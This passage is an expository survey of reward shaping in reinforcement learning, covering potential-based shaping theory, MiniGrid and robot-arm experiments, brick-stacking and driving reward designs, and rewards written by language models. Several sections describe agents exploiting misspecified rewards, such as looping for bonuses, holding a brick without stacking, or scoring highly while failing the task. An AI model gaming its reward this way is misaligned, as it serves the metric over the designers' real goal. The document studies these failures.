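Gupta and colleagues' learner builds a model of the environment from counts of what it has seen, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and plans with the result. The standard version of this method keeps exploring everywhere, since the reward could be in any state it has neglected. Their version scales the bonus by Ṽ, so that it explores unpromising states less, and caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). If the capped estimate for an action is below V\*(s) by at least some margin Δ, the learner gives up that action after on the order of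 (βṼ_max/Δ)² tries, where Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ. It also stops visiting every state that it could reach only through such actions.

They measure the result by regret, the total reward lost over T attempts compared with always following the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors, its main term is

HβṼ_max √(S′AT),

where H is the length of an attempt, A the number of actions and S′ the number of states that remain after this pruning. The standard bound has H² in front and all the states under the root. If an attempt can earn at most 1 and Ṽ is never above V\*, then with H = 100 and β = 1.5 the factor in front falls from 10,000 to at most 150. Since the average loss per attempt shrinks as √(S′/T), the number of attempts needed for a given average loss is proportional to S′. Ruling out 99% of the states would cut it by a factor of 100, once T is large enough for the main term to dominate.

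Simulations in small mazes support this. Shaping helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, because the agent could ignore the other side. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there was little to ignore. In these tests, Ṽ was the true V\* multiplied by a random factor in each state, so they measured how well learning tolerates errors in a known answer. The theorem also applies to a learner rebuilt around Ṽ, not to one that simply receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as an extra reward.

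Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, proved a similar result for a learner that starts with predictions of the optimal Q-values. Their regret bound replaces the usual count of all state-action pairs with a count of those where the predictions are badly wrong. This requires that the prediction for the best action in each state is not too low, and they give an example where no such improvement is possible without a condition of this kind. The asymmetry is the same as in Wiewiora's warning, since a guess that is too low may keep the learner from ever trying the action.

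In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) look for a measure of difficulty that also fits the algorithms people use. They analyse a simple planner that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m runs of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A available actions and attempts of T steps, the planner needs T²Aᴴ steps in total, where H = k + log_A m is the "effective horizon" (a different H from the one above).

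If a single sequence of T actions earns the only reward, H is about T. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, H is only about 1 + log_A T. With two actions and 20 steps, the factor Aᴴ falls from about a million to 40, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. H stays just as low if the agent receives all those rewards together at the end, because random play that gets more choices right still scores higher, which is all the planner needs.

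Laidlaw and colleagues describe potential-based shaping as a way to turn the first kind of task into the second, but this works for their planner only in some cases. Like GRPO, the planner compares whole returns, so it gains nothing from a potential that is zero wherever an attempt ends. Its effective horizon can shrink only if the designer makes the potential nonzero at some endings or uses a reward that does not come from a potential. A step-by-step learner, such as the one in the chain, does not have this restriction.

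Laidlaw and colleagues studied 155 deterministic games and grid worlds small enough to tabulate completely. In 104 of them, choosing the action with the best average result under random play was optimal. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 and in 15 of the other 51. They also made 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual one. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, the deep version of Q-learning. An older measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues call their predictions accurate, but correlations of 0.48 and 0.35 leave most of the variation unexplained. Nobody can yet reliably calculate in advance how much a given potential will help.

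### The same potential, shifted by a constant

These measures leave out the learner's starting values, among other things. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learner the ideal potential V\* on a 25-by-25 grid. With all Q-values starting at 1 or at −1, it failed to converge in 100,000 steps. Starting at 0, it learned fast but took much longer to become stable. Results also differed between starting values of −0.01 and 0.01, which lie on either side of 0.

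The threshold is zero because the best action earns exactly 0 under this potential. If the initial values are slightly below zero, the best action's value rises above those of the untried actions as soon as the learner tries it, and starting at such values did fix the instability. If the initial values are 1, every action's value falls when it is tried, so the learner has to try them all, often several times. If they are −1, even a poor action's value can rise, and the learner may settle on whichever action it happened to try first.

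Changing the potential has the same effect as changing the starting values, and is easier with a neural network. Adding a constant c to Φ in every state except the final ones changes each shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c, except on the last step, but doesn't change how Φ ranks those states. Müller and Kudenko choose c so that the first update raises the value of an action that increases the original potential and lowers the value of one that decreases it. With γ = 0.95, a task reward of 0 before the goal and starting values of 1, the right constant is −1, which cancels the starting values. In their grid tests with this reward, the learner found the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching constant.

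When each step gives a reward of −1 and the starting values are 0, the constant that cancels the step reward is −20. Ending an attempt in any way then earns a bonus, as in the lava grid. Here the bonus is about 20. Some runs learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out.

The size of the potential also matters on the last step. For a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and starting values of 0, Müller and Kudenko show that Φ should stay between 0 and 1. The count of correct choices in the chain breaks this rule because it reaches 19. With a potential of 0 at the goal, the final step earns 1 − 19 = −18, so the learner receives a large penalty for its first success and may avoid the last correct choice until its other estimates have come down. Dividing the potential by 20 solves the problem because the final step then earns 0.05. The first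 success still takes 125.5 steps on average.

Müller and Kudenko also tested shifted potentials with DQN on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. They used the car's speed as the potential, which is only part of the solution because the car has to slow down each time it reverses. Of the shifts they tried, only two led to policies that reliably solved the task. One was a shift of zero, and the other, which gave the best policies, cancelled the −1 reward per step.

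## Why shaped rewards can still mislead a learner

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent still has to find that policy, and the shaping rewards affect how it explores. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as the potential. They use the 1999 theorem to show that this shaping cannot make a wrong policy optimal, and they confirm the result on a three-state task with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward. They leave the question of whether shaping speeds up learning to later experiments.

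### A small reward close by

A teaching example shows how an agent can miss the best policy. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) uses a 5-by-5 grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, falling into a pit ends the attempt with a reward of −10, and every other step gives −0.1. Jueng invites students to change the pit's reward to +5. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, and the goal is eight. At γ = 0.95, going to the pit is worth about 4.0 and going to the goal about 6.4, so the goal is the better choice. Yet in all ten runs the Q-learner settled on a pit. Because falling in ends the attempt, an agent that finds a pit first rarely reaches the goal.

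If the pit's reward is above about 7.8, the pit is the best choice. At +20 the agents again went there in all ten runs, this time correctly. The agents behave the same way in both cases, and Jueng admits to having first mistaken the +5 case for an agent exploiting a badly written reward. The only way to tell the cases apart is to compare the agents' behavior with the optimal policy, which is easy to compute for 25 squares but not for a robot arm.

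Jueng's edited reward does not come from a potential. A potential can set a similar trap, however, and it does not need a pit.

### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose an agent stands at the closed end of a corridor, with the goal two squares away on the other side of the wall. The way round takes 16 steps, and the first five go straight back down the corridor. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, the discount factor γ is 0.98, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

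Standing still earns 2 − 0.98 × 2 = 0.04 per step. The first step back earns 2 − 0.98 × 3 = −0.94, and the five steps back lose 4.5 in total before discounting. Over an unlimited future, standing still is worth 2 and the detour is worth 2.74, because the agent recovers the losses and also collects the goal's reward, discounted to 0.74. The detour is therefore better, as the theorem guarantees, but an agent that has never completed it has experienced only the losses.

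*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a maze task in which a straight-line distance reward led the policy to walk towards the goal and press against the nearest wall. The designers placed ten waypoints along the correct route and rewarded progress from one to the next. This kept the policy from getting stuck, but it worked only because the designers already knew the route.

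Even without a wall, the immediate reward can have the wrong sign. Müller and Kudenko show that this is unavoidable for small changes in a continuous potential. For example, suppose the robot arm's potential is minus its distance from the block in centimetres, again with γ = 0.98. At 10 centimetres, moving away by δ earns 10 − 0.98(10 + δ), which is positive when δ is below about 0.2. An arm that drifts away by a millimetre per step therefore receives a small positive reward each time. With positive potentials, small improvements earn negative rewards instead. Müller and Kudenko suggest potentials that grow exponentially, so that the smallest change that earns a reward of the right sign is the same everywhere, provided a constant shift has first cancelled the effect of the step reward and starting values.

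### Two distances compared in 160 runs

Whether a potential accounts for walls can determine whether it helps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, an agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one through a single opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a line of lava in LavaCrossing, where entering the lava ends the attempt. The map changes with every attempt. The agent sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares and has no memory.

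The sparse reward was between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, higher for faster attempts, and 0 otherwise. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The fourth reward was the plain bonus mentioned earlier, with no deduction when the agent retreated. Every agent trained with PPO for three million steps on the same settings, and each combination had ten runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered the main comparisons and statistical tests.

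The main measure was the area under the learning curve, which is the average success rate over all of training. An agent that always succeeded would score 1. The table shows the mean score over ten runs, followed by the number of those runs in which the agent never learned the task.

| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
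| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56; 1 failed | 0.45; 3 failed | 0.84; 0 failed | 0.00; 10 failed |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44; 2 failed | 0.45; 1 failed | 0.79; 0 failed | not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89; 0 failed | 0.90; 0 failed | 0.88; 0 failed | 0.00; 10 failed |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94; 0 failed | 0.82; 0 failed | 0.65; 3 failed | not tested |

In LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential helped a great deal, but the straight-line potential made no detectable difference. The shortest-path potential's advantage over the sparse reward was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) but much clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

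The sparse-reward agents' failures help to explain this. After the early phase, they rarely died but ran out of time. With the larger view, 88% of those timeouts came before the agent crossed the lava line. The agents needed to find the opening, and the shortest-path potential rises along the route through it. With the same view, 23% of the final attempts under the straight-line potential timed out without crossing, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential.

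The sparse reward already worked well in SimpleCrossing, leaving little room for improvement. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning, and the area fell by 0.12, a statistically significant difference across runs (p = 0.002).

All 20 agents with the plain bonus failed, and their final policies moved in loops in almost every test attempt. An attempt that timed out collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, whereas potential-based shaping with the same distance gave 2.05 to 2.50.

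### A larger reward for dying than for moving forward

LavaCrossing also shows what the zero potential at the end of an attempt can do to an agent that is still learning. The start and goal are √72, or about 8.5, squares apart in a straight line. Halfway there, the distance is 4.24 and the potential is −0.5. The best possible step towards the goal shortens the distance by one square, which raises the potential to −0.382. With γ = 0.99, that step earns

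0.99 × (−0.382) + 0.5 ≈ 0.12.

A step into the lava ends the attempt, where the potential must be 0, so it earns

0.99 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The fatal step earns four times as much reward as the best safe one. As explained earlier, this evens out over a whole attempt because an agent that dies has collected the rest of its shaping reward at once, but a new agent hasn't learned this yet.

The deaths in the first 500,000 training steps fit this account. With the larger view, 22.5% of attempts ended in lava under the sparse reward, 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Both potentials reward the fatal step, so the zero at the end does not explain why the straight-line potential did worse. It probably did worse because it often rises straight across the lava, while the shortest-path potential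 rises along the lava's edge towards the opening.

The agents with the plain bonus died least, in 7.7% of attempts, but they never learned to reach the goal either.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried to discourage deaths by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on squares next to lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early attempts ended in lava. The change may have failed because it lowers the reward for stepping onto such a square but raises the reward for stepping from there into the lava from 0.5 to about 0.62, since the final potential is still zero. It also penalises going through the only opening, which lies between lava squares.

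### Loops without an explanation

The three failures of the shortest-path potential in SimpleCrossing, all with the smaller view, are harder to explain. These agents ran out of time in almost every training attempt, and their final policies always looped. The other seven runs ended with success rates between 94% and 100%.

One possible cause of the failed runs was the small reward for standing still, as in the corridor. With this potential, each step spent standing still earns 0.01 times the fraction of the starting path length that remains. An agent that stays near the start for all 324 steps collects about 3.2 before discounting. In the failed runs, attempts that timed out collected more total reward (2.51 to 2.77) than attempts that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

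Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an attempt, which turns the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, and the policies looped about as often as before, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation. The shift also gave the final step into the goal a shaping reward of about −0.9, and learning was slower than with the sparse reward.

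They suggest two other possible causes, which they did not test. The first is the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate the value of the agent's situation. If the critic already gave the exact shaped values, shaping would have no effect on the policy's updates, which parallels Wiewiora's result about starting values. In practice the critic has to learn those values, and they include a potential that depends on the agent's position on the full map, while the critic's input covers only 25 squares. The second is the automatic rescaling of rewards during training, which changes the size of the shaping signal.

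They had also expected shaping to help more when the agent saw less, because the potential would supply information the agent was missing. They found no sign of this in their registered test, which counted the steps from the barrier to the goal, though the margins of error were wide.

The study used two small grids, one learning algorithm with a single set of settings, and agents without memory, so its figures may not carry over to other learners. The program also computed both potentials from the complete map. An agent might have benefited as much from receiving the shortest-path distance as an input, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test that. The study does show that potentials with the same guarantee can produce very different learning, even when everything else is equal.

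### Other ways to measure distance or progress

Earlier experiments found the same pattern with rewards that lack the guarantee. *The Laplacian in RL* (2018) compared straight-line distance with a learned distance, in which two squares are close if the agent can get from one to the other quickly. In a single open room, every distance reward clearly beat the sparse reward. With two rooms or a difficult maze, the learned distance did best by a wide margin. The best-performing version combined the learned distance and the sparse reward in equal parts, because the learned distance alone changed too little near the goal.

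*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) instead changes what the agent maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of an attempt, so a designer has to make sure that many small rewards never add up to more than the reward for the goal. In this method, the agent maximises the largest single discounted reward. It cannot gain by collecting the same reward repeatedly, and an agent at the wall keeps the reward for having come that close, so it loses nothing by turning back. The designer only has to give better states larger rewards and the goal the largest. This outperformed the usual objective in the paper's maze experiments. It removes the penalty for the detour but does not help the agent find where the detour begins, and the shortest-path reward still worked better than the straight-line one.

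### Using pairs of attempts to escape a dead end

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) call such dead ends *local optima* in *Keeping Your Distance*. These are outcomes that look best to the learner because every small change to its behaviour lowers the reward. In the reward they studied, the learner gets 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise the negative of its final distance from the goal, usually once at the end of an attempt. This is not potential-based shaping, but reaching the goal still gives the highest reward.

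If the designer knew where agents get stuck, a reward for ending far from that place would drive them out. Trott and colleagues let the agent find the place itself. Their method, *Sibling Rivalry*, makes two attempts from the same start towards the same goal and treats the end point of each as a place for the other to avoid. A failed attempt that ends at s receives

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)),

where g is the goal, ḡ is the other attempt's end point and d is the distance.

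In the corridor example, suppose one attempt ends at the wall, two squares from the goal, and the other ends at the mouth of the corridor, seven squares from the goal and five from the wall. Under the plain distance reward they score −2 and −7, so the agent learns to go to the wall. The new rule rewards getting away from the wall, so the second attempt scores −7 + 5 = −2. If it had gone round the corner and ended eight squares from the first attempt, still seven from the goal, it would have scored 0.

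The attempt at the wall would also score 0, so the method usually leaves it out of training. The method trains on the closer attempt only if that attempt reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. Once most attempts succeed, ḡ is close to g and the two distances cancel, so failures score about 0 and successes score 1, as in the original sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues ran each method five times in a 10-by-10 maze. PPO with the plain distance reward never reached the goal and always ended up in a corridor along the top. With Sibling Rivalry, it reached the goal in all five runs. A curiosity bonus, which rewards surprising outcomes, succeeded in one run, as did Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from failures by treating the place reached as the goal. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped wall, the plain distance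 reward again failed and Sibling Rivalry solved the task.

An agent can get stuck even when no wall blocks its way. In another task, the agent moved around a blank 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. Every correct switch reduced the number of wrong pixels, so the agent never had to increase its distance from the target. But if, say, 20 of the 169 pixels should be on, a random switch on the blank grid is wrong about 88% of the time. The agents with the plain distance reward soon learned not to switch pixels and never made progress.

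The same thing happened in the video game Minecraft, where an agent had to build a given structure of up to 34 blocks within 100 steps. When rewarded for reducing the number of wrong blocks, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build many of the structures exactly. The agent saw the game in first person, but the reward came from an exact three-dimensional record of the blocks. Trott and colleagues present this test as a demonstration at scale and did not run the other methods on it.

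Sibling Rivalry still needs some tuning. In the 10-by-10 maze, a low ε made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while a high ε returned it to the corridor at the top. The range of ε values that worked was narrower when straight-line distance fitted the maze less well. The designer no longer has to know where the dead end is, but must still choose an ε that suits it.

### Robot arms that stop touching the box

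The tests of shaping in *Hindsight Experience Replay* ended in a similar way. Andrychowicz and colleagues had a simulated arm push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and place it in the air. With a success-or-failure reward and goal relabelling, the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly. They then replaced that reward with

λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ,

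where g is the target position, s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and λ and p are settings. With λ = 0 the reward is minus the remaining distance raised to the power p, and with λ = 1 it is the reduction in that quantity. No version solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

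Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons why shaped rewards can mislead a learner. First, the shaped reward measures something different from success, which depends only on whether the object ends within a set radius of the target. Second, it penalizes clumsy attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

Even the version that did best, minus the squared distance, can mislead a learner this way. When a box is 20 centimetres from its target, the reward is −400 per step. A push of 5 centimetres in a random direction is as likely to move the box toward the target as the same amount away from it, but any sideways movement adds to the distance. The average squared distance after the push is 20² + 5² = 425, so an arm that cannot yet aim does better by leaving the box alone.

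These results do not count against potential-based shaping because, as a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS pointed out, the tested rewards were not of that form. The version with λ = 1 comes close, but it lacks the factor γ and replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple shaping that uses no knowledge of the task.

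A follow-up by many of the same researchers qualified this result. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of arm and a simulated robot hand with both kinds of reward. With relabelling, agents now learned from distance rewards, though they did better with success-or-failure rewards. Without relabelling, they usually learned more easily from distance rewards. The sparse reward's advantage in these experiments therefore depended on relabelling, which gave the learner successes it would otherwise have lacked.

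Plappert and colleagues give two further reasons why sparse rewards did better with relabelling. With a sparse reward, the critic only has to separate success from failure, instead of learning a complicated function of distances and rotations. A distance reward also favours the most direct approach, even when a hand would do better to grip an object properly before turning it.

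## What a hand-written reward costs to specify and to reuse

A sparse reward for stacking one brick on another needs only a test of whether the bricks are stacked. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) found that a simulated arm never learned the task from that test alone. They published the shaped reward that worked and some of the mistakes they made while writing it.

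### A brick-stacking reward, term by term

The arm has six joints and three fingers. In each attempt, it has 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. It receives a reward at every step, and the amount depends on how far it has got with the task.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
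| Reach, smooth version | Rises as that point gets closer to the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carry, smooth | Rises as the held brick gets closer to its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

Besides the weights, the designers had to choose the size of the box, the 3 cm threshold, the shapes of two distance curves, and the points on the gripper and bricks from which to measure. None of these choices carries over unchanged to another task, such as putting a mug on a shelf.

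Popov and colleagues trained ten agents on each version of the reward. Agents rewarded only for grasping and stacking learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made this much faster, but the agents still did not progress beyond grasping. They learned to stack only when the reward included the full set of terms, including the smooth ones. Learning to stack took fewer than 10 million steps, or less than ten hours on 16 robots.

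While tuning the reward, the team met an agent that held the brick and refused to stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. The weights make this easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose 100 steps remain and the arm is holding the brick right at its destination, earning 0.5 per step. Ignoring discounting, holding on earns 50. A successful stack earns about 100. If the arm drops the brick and never picks it up again, it earns at most 12.5 for staying near it. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth making only if

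100p + 12.5(1 − p) > 50,

so p must exceed about 0.43. An arm that can stack the brick one time in five earns more by never trying.

In another case, the agent learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was useless for stacking. In a third, it flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Each mistake looks obvious once someone sees the agent make it. Popov and colleagues warn that a small error in such a reward can make learning fail completely.

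They also found that they could drop the shaping terms by starting attempts at states along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the agent was sometimes only a few steps from success. With the sparse reward alone, every agent then learned to stack within 1 million steps. However, somebody has to supply the controller or a human demonstration. Outside simulation, the shaped reward also requires extra equipment to locate the bricks.

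### Published rewards for driving

Popov and colleagues found their mistakes by watching the agents. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes that remained in published work. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail, usually with help from those papers' authors.

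At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. The shaping encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. These behaviours usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the 13 rewards came from papers examined in detail, and none of those papers described the shaping separately from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy.

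Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for rewards. They look for unsafe shaping and for rewards that rank outcomes differently from people, tolerate too much risk, contain loopholes, omit something that matters, or count something twice. The last two checks concern tuning by trial and error and incomplete descriptions.

The check on rankings compares a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

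The check on risk is stricter. A simple reward might give 1 per kilometre and subtract a penalty of C for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip then earns 5 − C, so any penalty above 5 ranks it below a parked car, which earns 0. But a car that crashes once every d kilometres earns d − C per crash, which is better than staying parked whenever d exceeds C. With a penalty of 50, the reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 51 kilometres. The penalty would have to equal the shortest distance between crashes, in kilometres, that the designer could accept, which is very large for ordinary traffic.

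Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even distance for the nine rewards and compared it with a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. None of the nine required safer driving than that. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.)

One reason to keep the crash penalty small is that an untrained agent crashes constantly and, under a realistic penalty, may correctly learn not to drive at all. No single value can both reflect how bad a crash is and keep the agent driving while it learns. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty fixed in the task reward, but starting training with a weaker one and raising it as the agent improves.

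"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews ten papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. Eight of the teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent and adjusted the terms until it drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward, discount factor, stopping rules and length of a time step in full, so another team could not have reused most of these rewards from the published descriptions.

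### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward function from a description of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on tasks from MiniGrid. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward as a short program that could read the agent's position, what it was carrying and a description of the latest event. In the refined version, the researchers briefly trained an agent on each draft, then gave the model the results and warnings about common failures, for up to three rounds.

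The table shows average success rates over ten runs, in per cent, for six of the nine grid tasks.

| Task | Sparse reward | Single draft | Refined draft | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
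| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Refined drafts did very well on DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and on KeyCorridor. Both tasks have stages that a program can recognise. On LavaGap and FourRooms, every kind of shaping, including the human-written reward, scored below the sparse reward. The human-written reward was only about a point behind on LavaGap.

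Success rates from single drafts varied widely on DoorKey-8×8, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One draft gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, like the bicycle that circled its starting point, and succeeded about 5% of the time. Other drafts contained interface errors, such as using the wrong numbers for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

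Whether the rounds of feedback caused the improvement is less clear. When Wang and colleagues gave the single-draft prompt the same interface description and general warnings, the advantage of refinement varied between tasks and models. None of their six comparisons, made with three language models, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Using the same number of model calls to generate several candidates was also competitive with refinement. A good part of the gain probably came from the warnings, which people had written after studying how rewards fail.

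*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods that use language models to write and revise rewards, running them with Claude Opus 5 on 21 simulated robot tasks. A typical search has five rounds of eight candidate rewards and trains a policy on each candidate, usually for a million steps, which adds up to 40 million steps per task. A single real arm running at Popov and colleagues' 20 steps per second would need 23 days, so a search like this is better run in a simulator. The paper also tests 30 refinements to the procedure, of which only four clearly helped.

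The policies still need checking. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the maximum score, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The benchmark's scoring rule was partly responsible, since two hand-scripted policies got similar scores by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, but these failures are hard to dispute.

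Generated rewards are also still often useless. Across 20 robot-hand tasks, *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found that 21.2% of the rewards generated by Eureka, a well-known reward-generation method, gave no useful learning signal. Another 10.4% let the agent score highly while failing the task. For a second method, URDP, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%.

Language models have made it much easier to propose a reward, and on some tasks they write better ones than people do. The designer still has to test the proposals in training runs and define success in terms that a program can measure.

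### A reward tuned to one learner

After writing a shaped reward, a designer will want to reuse it. People often say that shaped rewards generalise poorly, which can mean several things. The reward may work only with the learning algorithm used to tune it. It may be correct only in the settings the designer had in mind. Or it may push the agent towards the designer's own way of doing the task when there is a better one.

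*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small game called Hungry Thirsty to study how reward design depends on the learner. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

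Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. The four correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. They also ranked 107 rewards written by experts under each of four learning algorithms. The rankings under PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method, had a correlation of 0.25, and the other five pairs had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13.

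Low correlations could partly reflect chance differences between rewards that work about equally well, but the researchers repeated the most extreme cases many more times and the differences remained. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, the total training score was at least four times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

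In one experiment, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Each tried about four rewards, and 97% of them used shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse reward.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the researchers' definition, meaning that each had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is a fairly low bar, but some of the gaps were very large. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 over training with a variant of DQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

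Switching to a stronger learner can also expose a bad reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds beyond which an agent's behaviour changes and its performance on the true objective falls sharply. A weak learner may never find the loophole in a reward, so the reward looks sound and the designer has no reason to fix it until someone uses it with a stronger learner.

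### Settings the designer did not picture

A reward can also make the wrong behaviour optimal in a new setting, regardless of the learning algorithm. In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 of the 30 participants (83%) wrote rewards whose best policy was correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 (47%) wrote rewards that were also correct when the food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 did not realise that they had specified the wrong task.

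One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. In the easy layout, a successful trip to the food takes three steps each way, with about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and averages about 0.7 per step. The agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty on 73% of trips, so going is worthwhile.

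In the hard layout, the food is nine steps away. The longer walk lowers the average reward for a successful trip to 0.5 per step, and the agent reaches the food in time on only 39% of trips. Under this reward, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat.

Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how people think about rewards. At some point, 83% of the participants set rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned the total reward accumulated over time, which is what the agent maximises.

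In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers will always make mistakes like this. A designer thinks of some training scenarios and writes a reward that works in those. The agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in the context of those scenarios.

If M is the training environment, R the true reward and R̃ the written one, the method assumes that the designer chooses R̃ with a probability proportional to

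exp(β × the true reward earned in M by an agent that optimises R̃),

where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability for each possible true reward.

In one test, the training maps contained no lava and the test maps did. Two candidates for the true reward that differ only in the value they give lava make the written reward equally probable, because no agent could touch lava in training. The designer's choice of reward therefore gives no evidence about which candidate is right. An agent that follows the written reward literally would use whatever value that reward happened to assign to lava. An agent that plans cautiously over all the remaining candidates goes around the lava because it might carry a large penalty. This works only if the agent can tell lava apart from the terrain it has already seen.

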